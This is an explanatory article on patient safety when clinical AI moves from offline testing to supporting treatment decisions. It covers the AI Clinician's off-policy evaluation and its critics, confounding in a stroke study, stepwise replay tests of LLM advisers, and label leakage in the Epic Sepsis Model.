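# Patient safety when clinical AI is tested offline and then supports physicians' treatment decisions

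## What do "offline" and "decision support" mean?

Clinical AI is software that uses a patient's data to produce something meant to guide their care, such as a risk score, an alert, a suggested dose or a written opinion. Older systems are mostly statistical models fitted to hospital records. Many newer ones use large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can read clinical notes and write advice.

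People who build or buy clinical AI usually call it safe for two reasons. It first runs "offline", on the records of patients whose care is already over, so its output cannot affect them. It then provides "decision support", meaning that it gives a clinician information or a recommendation and the clinician decides. Both terms cover a wide range of arrangements, and a patient's protection depends on which arrangement the hospital has.

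### Predicting a risk and recommending a treatment

Two kinds of clinical AI have been developed for sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs that occurs when the body responds wrongly to an infection. Prediction models, such as the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System and the Epic Sepsis Model (both reviewed in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*), estimate which patients have sepsis or will soon develop it. They alert the staff but do not recommend what to do next. Treatment recommenders suggest a specific treatment.

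The AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London presented in 2018, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels) for sepsis patients in intensive care. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes how it uses 48 features from the electronic record to propose a broad dose band for each four-hour window. According to Wighton, in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, its developers meant it to help doctors decide, and they tested it on past US records, where mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses it would have recommended.

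A sepsis alert is easier to check than a recommended dose, because a flagged patient either develops sepsis or does not, and the record usually shows which. Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* that sepsis treatment has no established gold standard to compare a recommendation with. The paper was written by safety engineers from the University of York and some of the AI Clinician's developers. The effects of a dose also appear at different times. Blood pressure may respond immediately and the kidneys hours or days later, while the patient's final outcome may be weeks away. A large volume of fluid can help the heart's output now and raise the risk of kidney failure later, so a doctor who looks only at the next hour may approve of a dose that causes harm days later.

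### Five stages, and how each could harm a patient

Committees that approve research on people already sort AI projects by how close the output comes to a patient. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sets out three stages: a system that is still learning, one whose outputs researchers test but nobody uses, and one whose outputs influence real decisions. Slightly finer distinctions are useful for patient safety.

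When a system is tested on past records, only the research team sees the results. Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026) explain in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* that work at this stage must not affect anyone's care in any way, and that studies on de-identified records generally count as minimal risk. The remaining risks have little to do with the quality of the system's advice. They include breaches of privacy and incidental findings, such as a tumour on a training image that nobody had noticed. Although the episode of care is over by then, the patient may well be alive and untreated.

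In a **silent trial**, the system runs on current hospital patients, but the hospital hides its output from the staff treating them. Some teams call this shadow mode. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that the terminology varies and formal guidance is lacking. A silent trial can expose faults that tests on old charts can miss. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists several, including inputs that fail to arrive, data gaps that change in real time, and delays or alert volumes that would make the system impractical.

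Some doctors can see an AI system's suggestions even in a "silent" trial. MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* reproduces the registry entry for a planned silent trial in two London hospital trusts. Senior intensive-care doctors would act as evaluators, writing down the doses they would give before and after seeing the system's suggestion and rating that suggestion on a scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The duty clinicians would see none of this. As long as that separation holds, a bad recommendation cannot affect the patient's treatment.

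In a **simulation**, real physicians see the advice, but the patient is artificial. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports an experiment in which physicians worked through six invented sepsis cases in a simulation suite. They reviewed the data and examined a mannequin, and then an experimenter playing the bedside nurse asked them what fluid and vasopressor to give for the next hour. Researchers can deliberately show advice that would kill a real patient, because no patient can be harmed. Simulation can come before the silent trial, as it did in the plan for the AI Clinician.

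With **live advice**, the treating clinician sees the output and decides what to do with it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement human-in-the-loop. The software can now harm patients only through how people respond to it. A physician may follow a bad recommendation, or a nurse may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well. False alarms can also take up time that another patient needed, and charts are unlikely to record that as a software error.

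Some software **acts without case-by-case approval**. Either it acts first and staff review afterwards, which Poursoltan and colleagues call human-on-the-loop, or it does the whole task and hands over only the cases that meet set criteria. A mistake reaches the patient before a reviewer sees it, so safety depends on whether the software hands over the right cases and whether staff can still undo its actions in the others.

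### The two safety arguments and what each takes for granted

The argument that offline testing is safe is mostly right. If nobody who treats the patient ever sees the model's output, the output cannot change a dose, and even a terrible recommendation is only recorded in a log file. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials partly because they let a team watch a model under natural conditions while clinical decisions go on as before, which eases the safety concerns.

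However, this shows only that the test is safe, not that the system is. To conclude that the system is safe, a hospital has to assume that offline results carry over to live use. During a silent trial, doctors treat patients exactly as they would have anyway, which makes the test harmless but the assumption doubtful. Once doctors see the output, they may treat patients differently, and this can change how the patients fare. Poursoltan and colleagues give the example of an alert that prompts staff to step in and prevent the predicted deterioration, which makes the model look less accurate than it did during the silent trial. They conclude that a silent trial can establish whether a model is accurate locally but cannot determine whether using it improves outcomes.

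Results may also fail to carry over because the test measured a surrogate outcome, which stands in for what happens to the patient. Examples include the accuracy of a diagnosis and the quality of a note. Surrogates are quicker and cheaper to collect than deaths or recoveries. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* cites a 2026 Kenyan trial in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. A hospital that had looked only at the diagnoses would have considered the AI a success.

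When the offline argument no longer applies, the system's supporters can concede that it may well give bad advice but still argue that it only advises and the physician decides. Festor and colleagues say a fault in a purely advisory system should have minimal impact. They compare such a system to satellite navigation in a car, since the driver can ignore it and follow the road signs. They add that the clinical team should still be able to function without the AI.

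Sepsis treatment is a good example in support of this view. Patients lose fluid in ways that no electronic record can capture. Habli and colleagues describe how software that lacks this information might recommend more fluid when any clinician at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. The clinician then overrides the system, which means deciding not to follow its advice, and the patient doesn't receive the extra fluid.

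The unstated premise is that the physician can tell good advice from bad. That is easy with the waterlogged patient, because the excess fluid is obvious, and a driver can likewise check advice against road signs. For many sepsis doses, the physician has no comparable check. Festor and colleagues describe dosing for the individual patient as mostly empirical, and a physician who is unsure of the right dose will probably catch a wildly wrong recommendation but accept a moderately wrong one.

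Habli and colleagues argue that the system adds little if clinicians take the time to form their own opinion in every case, but that nobody is checking the advice if clinicians accept it blindly. This dilemma is perhaps too stark, since a busy doctor can check selectively and spend the time on advice that looks odd. Selective checking only helps, though, if bad advice tends to look odd. It can also be weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to assume all is well when it gives no warning, without enough checking. Moral and legal responsibility for the result is a separate matter, because a physician can be fully responsible for a decision and still be poorly placed to get it right.

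### From supporting a decision to making one

Both arguments treat "the system supports" and "the system makes the decision" as separate categories, but engineers have long preferred a scale. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarises Sheridan's older scale, which has ten levels. At level 5, the machine acts if the user approves. At level 6, it acts unless the user vetoes it within a set time, so a user who does nothing lets the action through.

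*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels for clinical software, from A0 to A4. The table illustrates each level with the same order, which would raise the rate of noradrenaline, a vasopressor, for a patient in septic shock whose blood pressure is falling.

| Level | What the software does | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Displays the blood pressure trend, the current rate and the guideline | Works out the new rate and writes the order |
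| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends a specific higher rate | Accepts or overrides the advice, then writes the order |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Fills in the order, ready for release | Confirms, edits or cancels it |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Changes the rate on the pump, within fixed limits | Sets the limits beforehand and reviews the changes later |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages the blood pressure over hours or days and revises its own plan as the patient changes | Supervises the arrangement as a whole and steps in if needed |

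Each level applies to a particular task and action within a particular workflow, so the same product might be at A1 for noradrenaline and at A3 for something less dangerous. The most important boundaries are between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, the software begins to prepare actions that a computer can carry out, and Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorization for the specific case before any action is carried out. At A3, they no longer require that authorization.

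At A2 the decision still officially belongs to the physician, but this is the level where approval can most easily become a formality. To follow advice at A1, the physician has to act, for example by opening the order screen and typing a number. At A2 the system has already prepared the order, so rejecting it takes more effort than approving it. Such tools are already in use. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes one from Epic, a maker of electronic record software, that can query clinical data and fill in sets of orders by itself. A physician who confirms forty prepared orders in a row without reading them has in effect moved the system to A3, but without the fixed limits that A3 requires. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, fear that the usual model of AI-supported decisions will reduce the clinician to a "sense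 check" on the machine.

The hospital's own data may not reveal that this has happened. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that high agreement rates and low edit rates can result from either good advice or inattentive doctors. Disagreement is also ambiguous. They cite a study in which AI extracted quality measures from hospital charts, and nearly half of its discrepancies with the human reviewers were the humans' errors. Someone has to review the cases to determine who was right. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends human oversight before any high-consequence or irreversible action, because a nominal review at the end does much less good.

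Even at A1, part of the decision shifts to the software. The physician chooses, but the software has interpreted the data, and Habli and colleagues consider that interpretation an important part of the clinical task. This fully applies to the AI Clinician, which was designed for A1.

PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), which uses its own scale of autonomy, reports that most commercial products are still assistive or semi-autonomous and argues that the full value of AI lies at higher levels. Liu and Liu disagree, treating greater autonomy as optional and holding that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a given task. Under the American Medical Association's framework of October 2026, which Kallur summarises in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, a system must demonstrate its performance to gain clinical authority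 and continue to demonstrate it to keep that authority.

A few systems have reached A3 or come close. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared UpDoc, which tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take; clinicians set the targets and limits, and the software may withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help, as the Hindustan Times piece describes. Utah is running a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions, and a bill in the US Congress, H.R. 238, would authorize AI to prescribe. No physician decides the individual case in systems like these, so the argument from the physician's decision no longer applies to it. The software itself has to recognise when a case is beyond what it can handle and call for help, which Festor and colleagues require at the equivalent level of their own scale. Yet the regulatory guidelines examined in *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan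 and colleagues, 2026) address a model's average performance and do not require a reliable measure of confidence for each prediction.

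## How is a treatment recommender tested on past records?

A hospital record shows how a patient fared under the treatment the doctors gave, but not how the same patient would have fared under another. This matters far more for a treatment recommender than for a sepsis alert, because the most interesting cases are those where the recommender disagrees with the physician, and the record then contains no outcome for the treatment it recommended.

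Suppose a doctor gave a septic patient two litres of fluid and the patient died, whereas the software would have recommended half a litre and an early vasopressor. The patient might have survived on the software's doses or died sooner, and the records can't show which. Researchers can at best estimate the outcome from similar patients whose doctors happened to choose something close to those doses. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes how software that looks for the treatment with the highest estimated value drifts towards treatments that doctors rarely gave, for which the records provide the least evidence.

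### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the AI Clinician (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018) with reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which software searches for a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) that earns the highest total reward over a series of decisions. Such software usually learns by trial and error. Because the AI Clinician could not experiment on patients, it learned from decisions that doctors had already made.

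The training data came from 17,083 intensive-care patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, a public database of admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012 (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). The team divided each stay into 4-hour blocks. A clustering algorithm then assigned each block to one of 750 patient states, so that patients in the same state had similar vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements.

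The team also simplified the treatments by grouping fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, which makes 25 combinations. The lowest level meant none, and the other four divided the doses that doctors had given into quarters. The software scored +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient died, with no points for intermediate changes such as better blood pressure.

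Next, for each state and treatment combination, the team counted how often patients moved to each of the other states. Working back through these counts from survival and death, the software found the combination with the highest expected reward in each state. The team left out any transition that occurred fewer than five times, so the software could choose only among treatments that doctors had used reasonably often. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a later defence of the system, reported that more than 5% of patients had received the recommended combination in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, almost a third, at most 5% had received it.

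The team built 500 versions from different clusterings and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive care units. On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the physicians. The software generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the physicians gave. Patients received a vasopressor 17% of the time and would have received one 30% of the time under the software's policy.

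That score can be converted back into a death rate. The average reward would be 100 if everyone survived, and it falls by 2 for each percentage point of mortality. A value of 84.5 therefore implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, in a group where 16.4% died in hospital. (This ignores a small discount on later outcomes, which would make the implied figure lower still.) The same paper notes that attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had failed for 10 to 15 years. Given that history, the apparent halving of deaths from adjusting the doses of two old treatments is a reason to check the estimation method closely.

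### Off-policy evaluation, step by step

The figure of 84.5 came from off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody followed. Komorowski and colleagues used a common version called weighted importance sampling. It weights each past patient by how closely their treatment matched what the software would have recommended, then takes the weighted average of their outcomes.

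The calculation begins with the physicians' policy, meaning the probability that a physician would give each dose to a patient in a given state. Patient records don't contain these probabilities, so researchers estimate them. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) does this by finding the most similar moments in other patients' stays and counting how often those patients received each dose.

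Each patient then gets a weight. At every step, the researchers take the dose the patient actually received and divide the probability that the software would give it (p) by the probability that physicians would give it (q). They multiply these ratios over the whole stay:

w = p(a₁|s₁)/q(a₁|s₁) × p(a₂|s₂)/q(a₂|s₂) × … × p(aₙ|sₙ)/q(aₙ|sₙ)

Here a is the dose and s is the patient's state. If the software would always give a dose that physicians give 30% of the time, the ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If the software would never give that dose, the ratio is zero. Because the ratios are multiplied, a single zero removes the patient from the calculation, even if every other step matched.

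The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes, where G is the reward each patient earned:

V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A simpler version divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. It is right on average but extremely unstable. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tried it on sepsis records in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, and the estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to +100. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within that range but introduces some bias.

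The last quantity is the effective sample size, which shows how many patients the estimate really depends on:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

A hundred patients with equal weights give an effective sample of 100. Two patients with weights of 9 and 1 give an effective sample of about 1.2 (100/82), because the first patient's outcome almost entirely determines the estimate.

The effective sample shrinks quickly as stays get longer. If a policy names one dose for each state, and physicians give that dose 30% of the time at every step regardless of what they did before, then about 24 in 10,000 patients (0.3⁵) will match the policy throughout a five-step stay. Each of these 24 has a weight of roughly 410 and everyone else has a weight of zero, so one more death among the 24 would raise the estimated mortality by four percentage points. Over ten steps, the expected number of matches is 0.06, so most samples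 of 10,000 would contain no matching patient. Stays in the AI Clinician's training data averaged more than 14 steps.

Slightly more patients remain usable in real data, because physicians agree with one another more often about some patients than about others. But this uneven agreement also determines which patients remain. Gottesman and colleagues trained a similar sepsis policy and found that only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for the whole group, so an estimate for intensive care as a whole came from a few patients with short stays. Even for a policy that always copied the physicians' most common choice, only 167 patients were usable.

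One remedy is to "soften" the policy. Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the AI Clinician as if it gave its recommended combination 99% of the time and something else the remaining 1%, so no weight was exactly zero. This helps less than it sounds, because if the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 combinations, a step where the patient received something else gets about 1/2,400 of the weight of a step that matches, other things being equal. Sun and Tang soften more, mixing in 10% of the physicians' own behaviour, and also cap the largest weights. That makes the estimate steadier, but they are then testing a policy that is partly the physicians'.

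### The early criticism of the AI Clinician

Gottesman and colleagues published their warnings in May 2018, some months before the AI Clinician paper appeared, and three of the AI Clinician's developers were co-authors. They found that a policy of never giving any septic patient fluids or vasopressors scored better than the physicians under weighted importance sampling. This score was misleading because the only patients whose records match such a policy are those who received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

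The AI Clinician's results contained the same anomaly. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that the "zero drug" policy outscored the physicians in most of the 500 versions. They argued that the comparison was unfair to physicians. Some patients die despite the best possible care, and those deaths count in full against the physicians' policy. If the software would have treated those patients differently, the evaluation gives them weights close to zero, so their deaths hardly count against the software.

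Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system, using 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. They showed one patient whose blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period while their version recommended no treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues replied in March 2019. They objected, fairly, that Jeter and colleagues had used a small fraction of the original patients and a model of their own, and that one hand-picked case proves nothing about the original model. They also explained that the estimate for the zero-drug policy covers only the healthiest patients, and that the AI Clinician cannot be benefiting from the same effect because it recommends more vasopressor than physicians gave.

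That last answer is only partly convincing. It shows that the AI Clinician does not amount to a zero-drug policy. But the team also concedes that the method can rank a dangerous policy above the physicians because of which patients match, and does not establish which patients matched the AI Clinician. As another check, the team's reply reported simulating 2.5 million stays from their model, with a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in reality. However, the simulated patients received the physicians' doses, so the check provides little evidence about what would happen under the software's doses.

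Other researchers found reasons to expect problems with the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies recommended minimal treatment for patients with the highest organ-failure scores. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm had learned to associate that treatment with bad outcomes and had almost no data on the alternative. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports a similar point from Jeter and colleagues. Common treatments for very ill patients have reliably low estimated values, while rare ones may have high but noisy values, so an algorithm that picks the highest estimate will often pick one that is too high by chance. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains why the evaluation may not catch this. Doctors almost never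 withhold treatment from critical patients, so the score of a policy that did would leave out most of the deaths. That study deliberately avoided statistical off-policy evaluation.

The 4-hour blocks also drew criticism. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor and the pressure can recover. The summary of that block may then show a normal pressure and a vasopressor, and Jeter and colleagues warned that software could learn from this to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse. Sun and Tang later compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. Policies learned with one- or two-hour steps performed best overall when the researchers kept their estimate of the physicians' behaviour fixed. But shorter steps mean more ratios to multiply, which makes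 the weights more extreme and the estimate less stable.

### Confounding by indication

The AI Clinician's other main result was that mortality was low among patients whose doses had matched its recommendations. Mortality rose as the actual dose moved away from the recommended one in either direction, forming a U-shaped curve on a graph.

Gottesman and colleagues drew such curves for their own policy and for two deliberately bad ones, one recommending random doses and the other no treatment. All three curves had the same U shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. This was partly because most of the researchers' dose groups covered doses so small that they looked like zero on the graph. The other cause was confounding by indication. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, who die more often, so high doses are associated with high death rates even when they help. Any policy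 that mostly recommends low doses will therefore match the treatment given to patients who were going to do well anyway.

Komorowski and colleagues identified another weakness in their own graph. It averaged the gap between actual and recommended doses over a whole stay, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

To correct for confounding, researchers compare patients who were equally ill before treatment. This requires the data to contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, which no statistical test can confirm. The software's summary of each patient must also preserve that information. Gottesman and colleagues summarized patients by sorting them into 100 states, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of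 treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. At least some of these policies must have been wrong for many patients.

### A gain in stroke treatment that disappeared

Newer evaluations often avoid multiplying ratios over a whole stay. In fitted Q-evaluation, researchers train a separate model to predict a patient's eventual outcome from the current state and treatment, assuming that the policy under test makes all later decisions. They train the model one step at a time, so they can use every patient's records, not just those of patients whose treatment matched the policy throughout. But the estimate depends on how well the model fits.

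*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, August 2026) shows how such an evaluation can still go wrong. Rhee used a national registry of stroke patients from 20 South Korean hospitals and analysed 44,894 people admitted after a change of guidelines in 2018. The software chose among six drug strategies for preventing clots, both in the acute phase and at discharge. Its reward was based mainly on the patient's disability three months later, measured on a standard scale from 0 to 6. Rhee then estimated how much better patients would have done under the software's policy than under the physicians'.

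The standard analysis found a small gain over physicians. The gain grew to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002) when Rhee added a penalty for patients who deteriorated within the first 72 hours. To check how much of the reward reflected how ill the patients were on arrival, Rhee used a second model to predict each patient's disability from 743 items of information that excluded treatment, then subtracted the prediction from the reward. The adjusted reward measured how much better or worse each patient did than expected.

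| Outcome used as the reward | Estimated gain over physicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at 3 months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at 3 months, minus the expected disability | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early deterioration, both minus the expected level | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at 1 year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
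| Disability at 1 year, minus the expected disability | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

With baseline severity fully removed, the gain fell from +0.0101 to +0.0025, which is compatible with no gain. Even the larger gain was only about 6% of what Rhee takes as the smallest difference that matters to patients, which is one point on the disability scale, or 0.167 in these units. The p-values also came from 15 overlapping runs on the same patients, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

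Rhee had also run the usual sensitivity check, the E-value, which measures how strongly a factor missing from the data would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The E-value for the gain of +0.0101 was 18.37, so a missing factor would have needed roughly an eighteenfold association with each. Few factors have associations that strong, so the result passed the check.

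The E-value check missed the fault because it can detect only influences on the choice of treatment that are missing from the data, and the patients' severity was recorded. Severity had entered the calculation through the reward. Disability at three months depends heavily on how bad the stroke was, so in the evaluation, the good outcomes of mild patients could look like benefits of the treatments they received.

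A patient's prognosis at admission doesn't depend on later treatment, so subtracting it from the reward takes the same amount from both policies. With a perfect evaluation, the gap between two fixed policies would stay the same. The most likely reason it dropped is that the fitted model had treated some of the difference between mild and severe patients as a difference between drugs. Part of the drop may also have come from training the software on the adjusted reward, which produces a somewhat different policy.

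Importance sampling, which other teams still use, was unusable on these data even though there were only two decisions per patient. The effective sample was 93.6 patients out of 44,894, or 0.21%, well below the 10% minimum in a common rule of thumb. Some teams also still report the learning algorithm's own estimate of its policy's value instead of evaluating the policy separately. Across about 450 training runs, these estimates were 5 to 131 times higher than those from fitted Q-evaluation. The algorithm chooses whichever treatment has the highest estimated value, so it tends to choose treatments whose value it has overestimated.

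The study covers only one country's specialist hospitals, where most patients already received guideline treatment and there was little room to improve. Nearly all the recorded information stayed the same between the two decisions, so the problem was barely sequential. The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate, although correcting for this raises the gain only to about +0.0045. Two analyses by other methods supported the conclusion. In one, the estimated benefit shrank by 75% to 90% after the same adjustment, and the other found no significant reduction in repeat strokes. These findings don't prove that the AI Clinician's result had the same fault, but Rhee notes that its evaluation relied on weighted importance sampling alone and included no check of the reward.

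### What newer estimators repair

The newer methods solve part of the problem. Fitted Q-evaluation uses data from far more patients, and in earlier work that Rhee cites, it ranked candidate policies much more accurately than direct estimates did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 against less than 0.3. Doubly robust methods combine a fitted model with importance weights so that each can correct some of the other's errors, but the combined estimate can also inherit those errors. In the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, the fitted model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, although a value of 50 would already mean that no patient died. The doubly robust estimate relied on that model and made the learned policy look better than the physicians'. This advantage disappeared when the researchers used the weights alone.

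In November 2026, Pei and colleagues described a sepsis recommender that illustrates current practice. An LLM trained to imitate physicians proposes several doses, and a separate numerical model picks the one with the best estimated outcome. This keeps the policy's choices closer to the recorded treatments than if it searched every possible dose. Its doubly robust score exceeded the physicians' by 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), and fitted Q-evaluation gave a consistent result. This test was better designed than the AI Clinician's in 2018. However, two methods that learn from the same records can give consistent results while sharing the same confounding, and the researchers say that staying close to physicians' choices does not guarantee enough data for every dose selected.

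Other methods deal with information that the records lack. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the available measurements as indirect evidence about unrecorded parts of a patient's condition. The researchers tested it in a sepsis simulator, where 2,880 possible patient states looked like only 1,440 to the evaluator. In a simulator, unlike in hospital records, a policy's true value is known. The policy under test had a true value of −2.275, which was worse than the −1.799 of the policy that generated the data.

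A more cautious approach is to calculate how badly a policy could perform. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) lets the analyst set a number, Λ, for how much hidden confounding to allow, with 1 meaning none. In a simulated sepsis problem, one estimate of a policy's value fell from 0.546 at Λ = 1 to 0.454 at Λ = 2 and 0.381 at Λ = 4. A hospital could use this method to check whether a policy still looks better than current care under a pessimistic assumption. However, it cannot determine the right Λ from the records, so it needs someone who knows the ward to judge how often doctors act on things they never write down, such as fluid losses, which matter so much in sepsis.

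No estimator can supply outcomes for treatments that nobody gave. Gottesman and colleagues therefore recommend testing only policies that stay close to what physicians already do, and using the records to find which existing choices worked best. This advice is sound, but it limits what a developer can claim. Past records can support small changes to current practice much better than radical ones, which are the changes that could do the most good or harm.

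### Replaying admissions to test LLM advisers

Off-policy evaluation requires knowing how likely the software is to choose each treatment. Pei and colleagues could calculate this because they restricted their LLM to 25 dose combinations. Most LLM advisers write free text about tests, diagnoses, drugs and discharge, so there is no fixed list of options to assign probabilities to. Researchers usually test these advisers by giving them a case and having reviewers or another model grade the answers.

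Tests often give the system the complete case and grade only its final diagnosis, which is far easier than treating a patient whose results arrive over several days. In a stepwise replay, researchers instead release the information in the order it became available and ask for a decision at each point. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, did this in November 2026 with 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from a US database and 108 published case vignettes from several specialties. They removed the treating clinicians' own assessments and plans so the systems could not copy them. At each checkpoint, a system received the results so far and its own earlier decisions, and had to recommend tests, treatments and next steps.

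An LLM judge rated every decision for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Annotators with clinical backgrounds also rated a sample of 300 complete replays, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. The raters knew the final diagnosis but had to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. The published rates are calibrated to the human ratings.

In the hospital cases, 55.2% of the replays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 76.2% for the US admissions and 39.6% for the vignettes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest commercial model in the study, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the hospital replays, but 35.2% of those successful replays included a potentially harmful decision. The systems ranked differently on diagnosis than on safety.

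The most common failure in the hospital cases was leaving out an urgent action (42.0% of failures), followed by settling on a diagnosis too early (15.0%). A test that marks only the final diagnosis would miss most of these failures, because a system can correctly identify a heart attack at discharge after failing to recommend an essential drug on the first day. The share of potentially harmful decisions was 23.0% at admission and 29.0% at the last checkpoint before discharge, even though more evidence was available by then.

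Chen and colleagues also tested what happens after a system's first error. The system fixed the error in 24.8% of cases when they only told it to reconsider, and in 73.6% when they explained the problem and the right action. But the system made a new, unrelated and potentially harmful decision within two checkpoints after 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% when it was only told to reconsider. Some systems seem to have kept following the correction after new results had made it out of date.

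The rate per admission is much higher than the rate per decision because a replay with more checkpoints has more chances to go wrong. The figures also don't compare the systems with the doctors who treated the patients, some of whose decisions might fail the same review. Harm is also a matter of judgement. The LLM judge classified 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% by the human standard. When ten annotators rated the same 50 errors in a pilot study, their agreement on harm was only slightly better than chance.

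Replay has the same gap as the dosing records, because it contains only the results of what the doctors did. If a system requests a scan that the doctors never ordered, there is no result to return. If it advises against a drug that the doctors gave, the next day's blood results still come from a patient who took it.

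## Why do prediction models that did well on past records fail in live use?

Prediction models are easier than treatment recommenders to test on past records, but some that scored well have still been of little use on the wards.

Most of these scores are AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who has the event than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

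### Echoing what clinicians already suspect

Doctors often start treating sepsis before the patient meets the formal definition. They order blood cultures, measure lactate (which tends to rise in severe illness) and start antibiotics, and all of this goes into the record. A model that reads the record can then "predict" sepsis in patients whose doctors already suspect it. Researchers call this label leakage, because the model's inputs contain information about the answer.

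*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem in the Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used in US hospitals. The model scores patients from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the University of Michigan's medical center had set it to alert staff at 6 or above. The researchers used the highest score from each of 77,582 hospital stays between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They then repeated the calculation with earlier cut-off times.

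| Scores included | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The "first sign" was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. When the researchers excluded everything after that order, the model did no better than chance.

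Leakage probably explains only part of this drop, because records also contain less information early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. It used no information about doctors' orders, so it could not copy the doctors. Between the last two cut-offs, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, more than half as much as the Epic model's, which fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The scoring method may also have lowered both models' AUCs. Half of the septic patients met the definition of sepsis within five hours of admission, whereas the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours, so patients without sepsis had more chances to reach a high score.

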